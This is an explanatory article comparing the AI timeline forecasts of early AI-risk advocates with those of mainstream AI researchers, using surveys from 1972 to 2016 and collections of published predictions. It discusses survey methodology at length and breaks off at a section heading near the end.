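# Did early AI-risk advocates expect human-level AI sooner or later than other researchers?

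## Who is being compared, and what counts as a shorter timeline

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. Most arguments about timelines concern human-level AI, meaning a machine that matches people across most intellectual work. Estimates of its arrival have ranged from a few years to several centuries away. Since about 2000, people have also argued about whether such a machine could cause a catastrophe. Those who warned of this early are reputed to have expected human-level AI much sooner than other researchers did, though some of their defenders say they expected it later.

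### The two claims

The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the common version in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He wrote that alarm about hostile AI comes partly from "a misunderstanding of how far we really are" from machines with intentions of their own, and he thought it a mistake to worry about such machines at any time in the next few hundred years. He was explicitly criticizing prominent technology people outside AI. John Searle attributed a similar belief to one of the actual early advocates, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Searle summarized Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as saying that computers as intelligent as people are coming "soon", in a passage quoted in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015).

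Better evidence for the common claim comes from the early writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who with Bostrom did most to develop and spread the concern. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, quotes a 2001 prediction that Yudkowsky's own small team would build an AI that would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. By 1999 Yudkowsky had also guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010, and Garfinkel believes this fear was a substantial part of the case for founding Yudkowsky's institute. Garfinkel acknowledges cherry-picking these examples to show a bias. They also date from when Yudkowsky was trying to build advanced AI quickly, which makes them questionable evidence about people who warned against it.

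The same institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the opposite claim in its reply to Brooks and Searle. MIRI argued that readers who think Bostrom is unusually confident of early AI have the situation "exactly backwards". It cited a survey that Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. The most-cited AI researchers in the survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, assuming scientific progress continued without major disruption. Bostrom thought these figures put too little probability on late dates. He wrote that, even on the same assumption, a 10% chance of no HLMI by 2075 or 2100 seemed too low.

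That is evidence for a narrower claim than the one MIRI drew from it. Bostrom was objecting to the far end of the experts' range, and his remark doesn't show whether his own 50% date fell before or after 2050. MIRI was also defending its side in a public dispute, and it conceded that Bostrom was quite a bit less sceptical than Brooks about AI arriving early.

### The advocates

In this comparison, an early AI-risk advocate is someone who argued publicly before about 2015 that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or who worked for an organisation founded over that concern. Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later MIRI, on 27 July 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its first mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky concluded only sometime between 2000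 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study technologies and dangers on a scale of centuries. In 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, a discussion site whose readers answered regular polls.

These groups are rather different. A LessWrong reader who answered a poll had made no public argument by doing so, and may not have been worried about AI at all. Vague recollections also don't settle much. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a first-person account by a researcher who joined MIRI in 2014, says that people there mostly thought the risks were at least a decade away. Someone could have agreed with that whether they expected human-level AI in 2026 or in 2100.

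### The people they are compared with

Early AI-risk advocates are usually compared with mainstream AI researchers, which in practice means people who publish at the main conferences or whom other researchers cite heavily. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in top-tier venues, and was the largest survey of its kind at the time.

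AGI researchers are a separate group who work explicitly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than on systems for particular tasks such as translation. Many of them were not worried about risk. *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts, sorts people who made published predictions into AI researchers, AGI researchers, futurists and others. The AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers, by about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and by sixty or more among the least optimistic. Futurists, who write about long-run technology for a living or from enthusiasm, made predictions similar to those of the AGI researchers. The remaining group expected human-level AI later than the AI researchers did. Among predictions made since 2000, the earliest and latest group medians are seventy years apart, according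 to AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* Part of the difference between groups is a selection effect, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments and usually no special knowledge of AI. They are a useful check because they did not choose AI as a career. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a 2026 panel in which superforecasters and AI experts answer the same questions. The label comes from tournaments of the 2010s, so there are no superforecaster forecasts from 2001 or 2005. Futurists are the nearest substitute for those years.

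An advocate's timeline can be shorter than one group's and longer than another's. Müller and Bostrom's full sample, which included people from a conference on AGI and another on the philosophy of AI, had a median of 2040 for human-level AI, while the most-cited researchers within it had a median of 2050. An advocate who said 2045 that year would have expected human-level AI later than the full sample but sooner than its most-cited members, so a writer could accurately have described the forecast as either later or sooner than the experts'.

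### What a date means

A full timeline is a curve showing, for each year, the probability that human-level AI will have arrived by then. Surveys usually ask for three points on it, the years by which a person gives a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. The 50% year is that person's median date. A group's median date is the middle one when its members' dates are put in order, so a few extreme answers affect it less than they affect the mean. In Müller and Bostrom's full sample, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

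Asking only for a median date can hide large disagreements. Suppose two people in 2015 both give a median of 2060 for human-level AI. One gives a 10% chance by 2050 and 90% by 2070, and the other gives 10% by 2025 and 90% by 2150. The first thinks it is unlikely in the next 35 years. The second thinks it could arrive within ten years, but also that there is a fair chance nobody alive in 2015 will see it.

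Some dates also carry a condition. Let F(t) be the probability that the event happens by year t, and p the probability that it ever happens. On the assumption that it does happen, the probability that it happens by year t is F(t)/p, and the conditional median is the year at which this fraction reaches one half. Take someone who gives human-level AI a 40% chance by 2060, a 50% chance by 2085 and an 80% chance of ever arriving:

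- The unconditional median is 2085, because F(2085) = 0.50.
- The conditional median is 2060, because 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50.

The beliefs are the same, but the reported dates differ by 25 years. A person who gives the event only a 45% chance of ever happening has no unconditional median but still has a conditional one. Comparing one group's conditional median with another group's unconditional median therefore creates a gap that may have nothing to do with what either group believes. The 2012–13 survey has a milder version of this problem because it asked respondents to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. That assumption removes wars and pandemics from the forecast, which matters most for people who take such disasters seriously, such as FHI's staff, who studied them professionally.

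### Concern without a short median

People who worry about AI need not think it is near, although the common claim relies on that inference. Holden Karnofsky's reasoning in 2016 shows why. He ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, and was explaining why it would make AI risk a priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He held that view with moderate confidence, and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He gave no median. He wrote that AI risk would probably have stayed on his list without the 10% estimate, but that he needed the estimate to rank the cause as high as he did.

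A decision of this kind depends on how likely human-level AI is to arrive before preparation is finished. If learning to make such systems safe takes 20 years, and there is a 10% chance that they arrive within that time, a funder who waits accepts a 10% chance of being too late, whether the remaining 90% lies mostly in the 2050s or in the 2300s. MIRI made the related point that hearing that AGI is 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI were 250 years away. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* sets a lower threshold, a 1% chance that a technology humanity might not survive arrives within a decade.

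Karnofsky's figure was not early by the standards of the field either. He noted that the most-cited researchers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 (median) or 2034 (mean), both within 20 years of 2016. He and those researchers could have had the same timeline and disagreed only about how to respond.

One objection to the argument is that its premise is false. Brooks took this view because he thought the relevant machines were centuries away. Kaj Sotala, co-author of a study of past AI predictions that Brooks had cited, replied that Brooks could hardly say nobody knows the date and also be sure it is remote. Sotala seems right, since someone who has no idea should leave some probability on the next few decades. The other objection is that work done too early is wasted. According to the 2014 account above, MIRI's own staff disagreed about whether a distance of a decade or more made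 the effort futile. Neither objection shows that people who worry about AI expect it soon. Scott Alexander, discussing a 2016 survey of AI researchers on his blog Slate Star Codex, observed that one can expect AI very soon and think it perfectly safe, or expect it late and want preparation to start at once. He added that past research had found only a modest correlation between beliefs about timing and beliefs about risk.

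### Which event, and in which words

People also put dates on different events and then compare the dates.

| Term | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| HLMI, 2012–13 survey | AI can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person |
| HLMI, surveys since 2016 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| AGI | A machine can perform any intellectual task that a person can |
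| Transformative AI | AI brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution |
| Superintelligence | An intellect greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest |
| Singularity, in Ray Kurzweil's sense | Machine intelligence multiplies human intelligence billions of times over |

Kurzweil, the best-known optimist among the futurists, expected a machine to pass for human in conversation around 2029 and the Singularity in the mid-2040s. The 2029 milestone is the closest match to HLMI, which the most-cited researchers expected by 2050. Comparing their date with his Singularity date instead makes him look only slightly early. Those researchers expected superintelligence to take up to a few decades more after HLMI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). Bostrom thought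 superintelligence might follow HLMI quickly, which a reader could easily mistake for a belief that HLMI was close. The early LessWrong polls are also hard to compare with HLMI forecasts because they were about the Singularity.

The wording of a question can change forecasts greatly even when the event hardly changes. When the 2016 survey asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the researchers' combined forecast reached 50% in 2062. When it asked when machines could do the same for every occupation, the answer was 2139. An advocate who said 2100 would have been later than mainstream researchers on the first wording and earlier on the second. With differences this large, a ten-year gap between two forecasts means little if the questions were worded differently. The economist Robin Hanson, in a conversation with AI Impacts, took this sort of instability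 as a reason to distrust researchers' 50-year forecasts altogether, which may go too far.

One group counts as having had shorter timelines than another only if both groups' forecasts were made in the same year, concern similar events, and answer similarly worded questions, and the gap between the groups is larger than the spread within each. The last condition is the strictest. With enough respondents, a small difference between two medians can be statistically significant and still be of little use. Some researchers in the 2016 survey were almost certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. When members of one profession disagree that much, a ten-year gap between their median and the advocates' would barely help anyone guess a person's group from their forecast.

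## Surveys of AI researchers from 1972 to 2016

The table lists the surveys that show when other researchers expected human-level AI, starting with a 1972 poll, so that their forecasts can be compared with those of the early advocates. Two rows come from the 2012–13 survey reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and the last two come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Where respondents gave a number of years rather than a date, the date shown is the survey year plus that number.

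| Survey | Who answered | Replies (response rate) | Event | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | Computer scientists in or near AI | 67 (unknown) | Intelligence at adult human level | – | 2022 | – |
| AI@50, 2006 | Audience of an anniversary conference | 123 (unknown) | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | – | After 2056 | – |
| AGI-09, 2009 | Attendees of an AGI conference | 21 (unknown) | Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
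| FHI Winter Intelligence, 2011 | Attendees of a conference on machine intelligence | 35 (41%) | Replacing humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | AGI and other AI experts, by interview | 37 (unknown) | Matching humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups together | 170 (31%) | Doing most professions as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
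| The same, one group | Most-cited AI authors | 29 (29%) | The same | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Etzioni, 2016 | Fellows of AAAI, an AI association | 80 (41%) | Superintelligence | – | After 2041 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 (21%) | Doing every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2031 | 2056 | 2116 |
| The same, other wording | Some of the 352 | – | Doing every occupation better and more cheaply | 2066 | 2106 | 2216 |

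The events and respondents differ a lot from row to row, which probably explains more of the variation in the 50% column than any change in opinion about AI does.

### Two early polls

The AI researcher Donald Michie published the 1972 results in *Nature*. British and American computer scientists estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Müller and Bostrom print the answers as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are almost certainly counts of people. If so, 18 people chose 20 years or less, 19 chose 50 years and 25 chose more than 50, which puts the median at 50 years, or 2022.

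Katja Grace's *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) notes that respondents seem to have had only five options, so someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Even so, the median prediction was further away than in almost every survey since, which doesn't fit the field's reputation for wild early optimism.

The respondents also judged the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Many of the researchers surveyed therefore took the danger seriously 28 years before the Singularity Institute was founded.

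In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field, polled their audience, which included many prominent researchers as well as graduate students and a few theorists. The organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 50 said in more than 50 years and another 50 said never.

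Voters gave much nearer dates when asked a different question the same day. Of 89 voters, 44 thought that within 50 years people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought, and only 19 said never. Understanding may well come before a full simulation, so the two results don't contradict each other. But an advocate who in 2006 predicted human-level AI by 2055 would have seemed rash if compared with the first result, though not with the second.

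### AGI conferences and interviews, 2009 to 2012

The next surveys mostly questioned people who worked on AGI or attended conferences about it, and these people gave nearer dates. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) surveyed attendees of the AGI-09 conference. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives 2040 as their median date for a 50% chance that a machine passes the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation. The corresponding dates were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam and 2045 for Nobel-quality research.

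Of all these samples, the attendees of FHI's Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011 were probably the closest to the early advocates. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 forms there for *Machine Intelligence Survey* and told attendees to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, with quartiles of 2040 and 2080. The medians exclude two more respondents who implied that human-level AI would never come.

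The attendees gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2150, a much later date than any other group gave for that probability before 2016. This fits Bostrom's complaint that experts put too little probability on late dates.

Only 16 of the 35 respondents worked in AI, robotics, computer science or engineering, and six were philosophers. Sandberg and Bostrom called the poll informal and the group self-selected. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* argues that the attendees probably expected AI sooner than equally expert people elsewhere, because a conference on AI's effects attracts people who think those effects are near.

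That argument is plausible, but the attendees still gave a later date than the AGI-09 group, even though many people belonged to both. Part of the ten-year difference arises because the attendees were asked about replacing humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, which is harder than passing a Turing test. Their date was five years later than AGI-09's date for Nobel-quality research. Samples of 21 and 35 are too small to establish a five-year gap, but they give some reason to doubt that in 2011 FHI's circle expected human-level AI unusually soon.

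Alexander Kruel's interviews produced the earliest median in the table, 2035. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) records that about half of his 37 experts worked on AGI. He also asked about an easier milestone, an AI that matched humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming but not necessarily at other work, such as nursing. And he asked the experts to assume favourable political and economic development. Each of these choices would tend to make the median earlier.

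Robin Hanson got a very different result by asking about past progress. Over several years, he informally asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. About half of the answers fell between 5% and 10%. At 10% every 20 years, going from no progress to human-level ability would take 200 years. The 2016 survey included similar questions, and AI Impacts did not find such distant dates in an initial look at the data, though it had not analysed them carefully. Hanson's result may therefore reflect the few people he asked more than his method.

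### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to 549 people. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to avoid terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which they thought would tie the survey to particular camps. In the table below, the dates and the chance of superintelligence are medians, and the chance of existential catastrophe is a mean. Both chances assume that HLMI arrives at some point.

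| Group | Replies (response rate) | 10% | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 8% |

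The philosophy and AGI groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, so they knew who was running the survey. Müller and Bostrom assumed that most people in the other two groups had never heard of them, and thought this explained the different response rates. If people closer to those who warned about AI tended to expect human-level AI sooner, both conference groups should have given earlier dates than the other two.

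Only the AGI group clearly expected human-level AI sooner, and only at some probability levels. Its date for a 50% chance was ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors, while the philosophy group's was two years earlier. The dates for a 10% chance were all within four years of one another, with the Greek researchers giving the earliest. For a 90% chance, the philosophy group's date was ten years later than that of the most-cited authors. The mean dates for a 50% chance were nearly the same for the AGI group and the most-cited authors (2073 and 2072), although a few answers centuries away have a large effect on the means.

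The philosophy group helps separate two possible explanations for the AGI group's early date. Its members had similar ties to the organisers and gave a similar chance of catastrophe, but they mostly did no technical work, and many were critical of large claims about progress in AI. Their date was close to that of the most-cited authors, who thought catastrophe less than half as likely. This suggests that the AGI group expected HLMI early because its members had chosen to work on AGI, not because they were worried, though four groups are too few to prove it.

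The groups differed more about what would happen after HLMI. The AGI group gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of HLMI, and the most-cited authors gave 50%. Someone who heard both groups talk about superintelligence could easily have assumed that they disagreed mainly about when human-level AI would arrive.

Attendees of the AGI conferences also gave 72 of the 170 replies, and their median date, 2040, was the same as the full sample's. Citing 2040 as the experts' date therefore relies heavily on people who had chosen to work on AGI. The mistake is easy to make because AI Impacts' summary of the surveys lists the full sample's 2040 as the date given by the most-cited authors, who gave 2050.

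The averages also leave out anyone who ticked "never". Of the 170 respondents, seven did so for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. Leaving out seven people has little effect on the 50% dates, but leaving out 28 makes the 90% dates look earlier than they should.

### How good is the most-cited group?

In a review for Open Philanthropy that he kept revising until July 2016, Luke Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, argued that only the most-cited group deserved much attention. Every other survey he knew of had at least one of three faults:

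- Most of the respondents were not AI scientists.
- Most of them were researchers or enthusiasts who worked specifically on human-level AI.
- Nobody had selected them by an objective rule. They had attended a particular conference, for example, or happened to talk to Hanson.

He was right that the list of 100 people invited was objective, but only 29 of them replied, and they may not represent the whole list. About 15 of the 29 must have given 2050 or an earlier year. Depending on what the other 71 expected, anywhere from about 15 to about 86 of the 100 expected HLMI by 2050. Both extremes are unlikely, but the replies alone aren't enough to narrow the range.

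Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 17 of the people who had not responded, to ask for their views. Two answered, and both gave dates earlier than the group's median. Muehlhauser took this as slight evidence against the worry that sceptics had been less likely to respond, though two replies are very weak evidence.

The worry had some basis. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research for decades, was a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference but refused to fill in the questionnaire, calling it biased and a waste of time. The invitation to the most-cited authors also said that Bostrom would use the answers in a book with "Dangers" in its subtitle, which may have put off others who shared Dreyfus's views.

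2050 is still the best single figure for when mainstream researchers in 2013 expected HLMI, but only because the alternatives are worse. Muehlhauser concluded very little from it, and his own 70% interval for the time left until HLMI ran from about 10 to 120 years.

### Two surveys in 2016

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had a single question sent to 193 AAAI fellows, asking when "we will achieve Superintelligence", as defined in Bostrom's book. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and presented the result as evidence that experts saw no threat.

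Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had warned publicly about AI, was one of Etzioni's respondents and had answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni had not asked about danger. Dafoe and Russell also argued that Etzioni's numbers agreed with the earlier survey, since more than half of the most-cited authors had expected it to take more than 25 years to reach a 50% chance of HLMI.

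Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument. The top category in Etzioni's poll includes both 2045 and 2300, and superintelligence should arrive no earlier than human-level AI. The poll does show that very few senior researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence by 2041, so it is a useful check on forecasts that early.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the larger survey, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran in May and June 2016. They invited all 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. This sample has none of the three faults Muehlhauser lists, though the results came out too late for his review.

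The response rate of 21% was lower than that of the most-cited group, but the organisers dealt better with non-response. They offered payment and left the topic out of the invitation, so sceptics had no reason to refuse in advance. They also compared respondents with a random sample of those who hadn't replied. Respondents averaged fewer citations (2,741 against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's date for HLMI, so these differences probably had little effect on the results. That finding also weakens the case for preferring highly cited researchers.

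Grace and colleagues combined the answers by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's three points and averaging the curves. The average curve reached 10% after 9 years and 50% after 45 years, or about 2061. Some later papers give this date as 2062, the figure given earlier.

### Tasks and occupations

Some respondents got a different set of questions. They first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated, and finally estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Their combined forecast for every occupation reached 50% after 122 years (about 2138), the much later date mentioned earlier. This was 77 years later than the forecast for all tasks.

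The date for all tasks is 77 years earlier than the date for all occupations, which is inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for all tasks should be the same or later. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers. But the organisers assigned the questions at random, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. One plausible explanation is that picturing a surgeon's whole job, and then the hardest job of all, makes people think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

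The form of the question also affected the answers. Grace's *Some survey results!* (2017) reported that people who named the year of a 50% chance gave a median of 40 years for machines to be able to do all tasks (HLMI). People who instead estimated the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. Combined with the difference between asking about tasks and asking about occupations, the effect could be very large. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

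These effects make it easy to exaggerate how early an advocate's forecast was. If someone in 2016 gave 2050 as the median date for human-level AI, that date would be 6 years earlier than the typical researcher's answer to the all-tasks question and 11 years earlier than the combined forecast for that question. It would be 88 years earlier than the combined forecast for all occupations.

The all-tasks question allows a fairer comparison because advocates usually talked about human-level AI or AGI, not the automation of every job. It is also closer to the questions in earlier surveys.

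The choice of researchers matters almost as much. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years for HLMI, and those with one from North America gave 74. Our imaginary advocate's forecast was therefore four years later than the first group's and 40 years earlier than the second's. An advocate in California whose colleagues had mostly studied in the United States could have seemed to disagree sharply with the profession while being close to its worldwide average.

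The researchers were also poor judges of where the profession stood. More than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, although their dates differed by decades. A third said they had thought about the question only a little or very little. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when a small group of the 2016 respondents answered the question again, their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

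### The baseline in 2011, 2013 and 2016

No survey from around 2011 provides a good baseline for mainstream researchers. The surveys from that time had median dates of 2035 and 2050 for human-level AI, but both used small samples with many AGI researchers or people interested in AI's effects. The last poll of a broader AI audience, in 2006, pointed to a date after 2056. A group that predicted 2060 in 2011 therefore expected human-level AI later than the people surveyed that year did, but may not have expected it later than the field as a whole.

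For 2013, the best baseline for mainstream researchers is the most-cited authors' median estimate of 2050 for human-level AI. The full sample's median of 2040 represents AGI researchers better than it represents the mainstream.

In 2016, researchers who were asked to name a year gave a median of 2056 for machines doing all tasks, and the combined forecast was about 2061. Grace and colleagues had deliberately made the definition of high-level machine intelligence harder to meet, so the shift from 2050 doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

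None of these surveys published separate dates for worried and unworried respondents, although at least four included a question about risk or about good and bad outcomes. The closest evidence comes from the 2011 FHI poll, in which Sandberg and Bostrom found that people who gave later dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI were much more likely to expect neutral consequences (a correlation of 0.8). Early dates showed no comparable link with expecting a bad outcome, and many attendees gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad results. But with 35 respondents and about 120 correlations to test, Sandberg and Bostrom could easily have missed a moderate link.

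The survey baseline includes researchers who were themselves worried about AI. By Dafoe and Russell's count, more than half of the most-cited authors who replied in 2013 gave at least a 15% chance that HLMI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Comparing an advocate's date with the survey results therefore shows how much the advocate differed from the profession, not how much worried people differed from unworried ones.

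## Collections of published predictions, and who chooses to predict

Scientists, philosophers and writers volunteered many of the best-known dates for human-level AI in books, talks and interviews, rather than in response to surveys. Collections of these predictions go back further than the surveys and include a few early advocates by name. But almost everyone in them chose to make a prediction in public, and people who do that may think differently from those who don't.

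### Turning statements into dates

The main collection comes from MIRI, which paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950, of which 95 were about when machines would match human cognitive ability. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed those 95 in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Armstrong worked at FHI and Sotala at MIRI, both advocate organisations.

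Armstrong reduced each statement to one year, and listed his rules when he released the spreadsheet:

- If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If someone dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, such as superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean in thirty years or at any time before then.

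The rules can produce dates that nobody had in mind. In his 2016 history of AI forecasts, Muehlhauser quotes John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, as saying in 1977 that the work ahead would take "five to 500 years". The midpoint of that range is 2229, but McCarthy was surely expressing ignorance rather than predicting a date.

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions commonly differed by fifty years, even among experts. They also reported no visible difference between experts and non-experts. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away according to 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). They concluded that no category of predictors stood out. If that were right, it would count against both claims about the advocates, because a person's background would make little difference to the date they predicted.

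### The misread column

The finding stood for about four years. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh repeated it in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), but Grace pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the public spreadsheet did not divide people into experts and non-experts.

The dataset did have columns for how each person had reached their prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". That last label seems to cover experts who relied on intuition without giving reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. It was applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matches the numbers of supposed experts and non-experts. Sotala suggested that he and Armstrong must have misread the column, and both agreed that their finding rested on the error.

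Both groups in the comparison were therefore mixed. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and two others appeared in both, because they had given reasons on one occasion and not on another. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both worked on AGI, counted as non-experts, while the magazine journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Grace thought that the label still matched real expertise fairly well, with only about ten of the 95 entries obviously in the wrong group. The correction removes the evidence that experts and non-experts agreed, but it doesn't prove that they disagreed.

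*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) later asked experts in AI and robotics and a group of non-experts the same question about HLMI. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the non-experts' median answer was 2039, much earlier than the experts'.

### The cleaned collection

By the time Grace published the correction, AI Impacts had already made its own version of the collection, described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results entered as one person's prediction, entries that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. The resulting version had 65 predictions.

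One fault in the original collection would have made the predicted dates look too early. Kurzweil had bet Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original collection listed Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's equally definite claim that no machine would pass by then.

To handle both sorts of claim, AI Impacts took one or both of two dates from each statement. The "minimum probable year" is the earliest year by which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist. The "maximum improbable year" is the latest year by which it implies that human-level AI is less likely than not to exist. A prediction of "about 2045" gives 2045 for both. A prediction only that human-level AI will not exist by 2080 gives a maximum improbable year of 2080 and no minimum probable year.

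If AI Impacts reads a prediction correctly, the minimum probable year it records can be later than the person's median date but not earlier. For example, someone who privately gives AI a 50% chance of existing by 2040 might say only that it will exist by 2060. That statement is consistent with their belief, and AI Impacts would record 2060.

The table shows the medians for predictions made since 2000. The last two columns also include earlier predictions. They come from Armstrong, who redid his analysis with AI Impacts' groups after the correction.

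| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median minimum probable year | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 41 | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

### What 13, 16, 6 and 6 people can show

The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is the best supported. Of the 13 AGI researchers, 11 gave a date earlier than the median AI researcher's. If both groups came from the same population, a split at least this lopsided in the same direction would happen roughly 3% to 6% of the time. That is decent evidence that the groups differed, but it doesn't show by how much.

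Part of the gap could come from when people made their predictions. Someone who thought in 2001 that AI was 30 years away would say 2031, and someone with the same outlook in 2012 would say 2042. AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier. Armstrong's percentages avoid this problem because they are based on the number of years from the date of each prediction, and AGI researchers were still twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict AI in 10 to 25 years.

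Six futurists are too few to show much. Even if they were a random sample of all futurists, a 95% confidence interval for the median prediction of all futurists would have to run from the earliest of the six dates to the latest. The same goes for the "others". AI Impacts gives their median as 2101 in one table and 2062 in another. The non-experts in the 2017 survey gave 2039, so people outside AI do not have a settled opinion as a group.

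The sorting was also rough. Grace says a colleague assigned people to groups quickly, mostly from what he knew about them and some searching, and he probably already knew some of their predictions. She suspected he was more likely to call someone a futurist if they sounded confident about futuristic technology. If so, the futurists' early dates result partly from how he classified people.

Finally, the predictors had different events in mind. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two examples from Kruel's interviews. Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean following roughly the same principles of information processing as people, even if the machine's abilities differ. Nils Nilsson replaced the question with one about when AI could do around 80% of human jobs.

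### Where the advocates are

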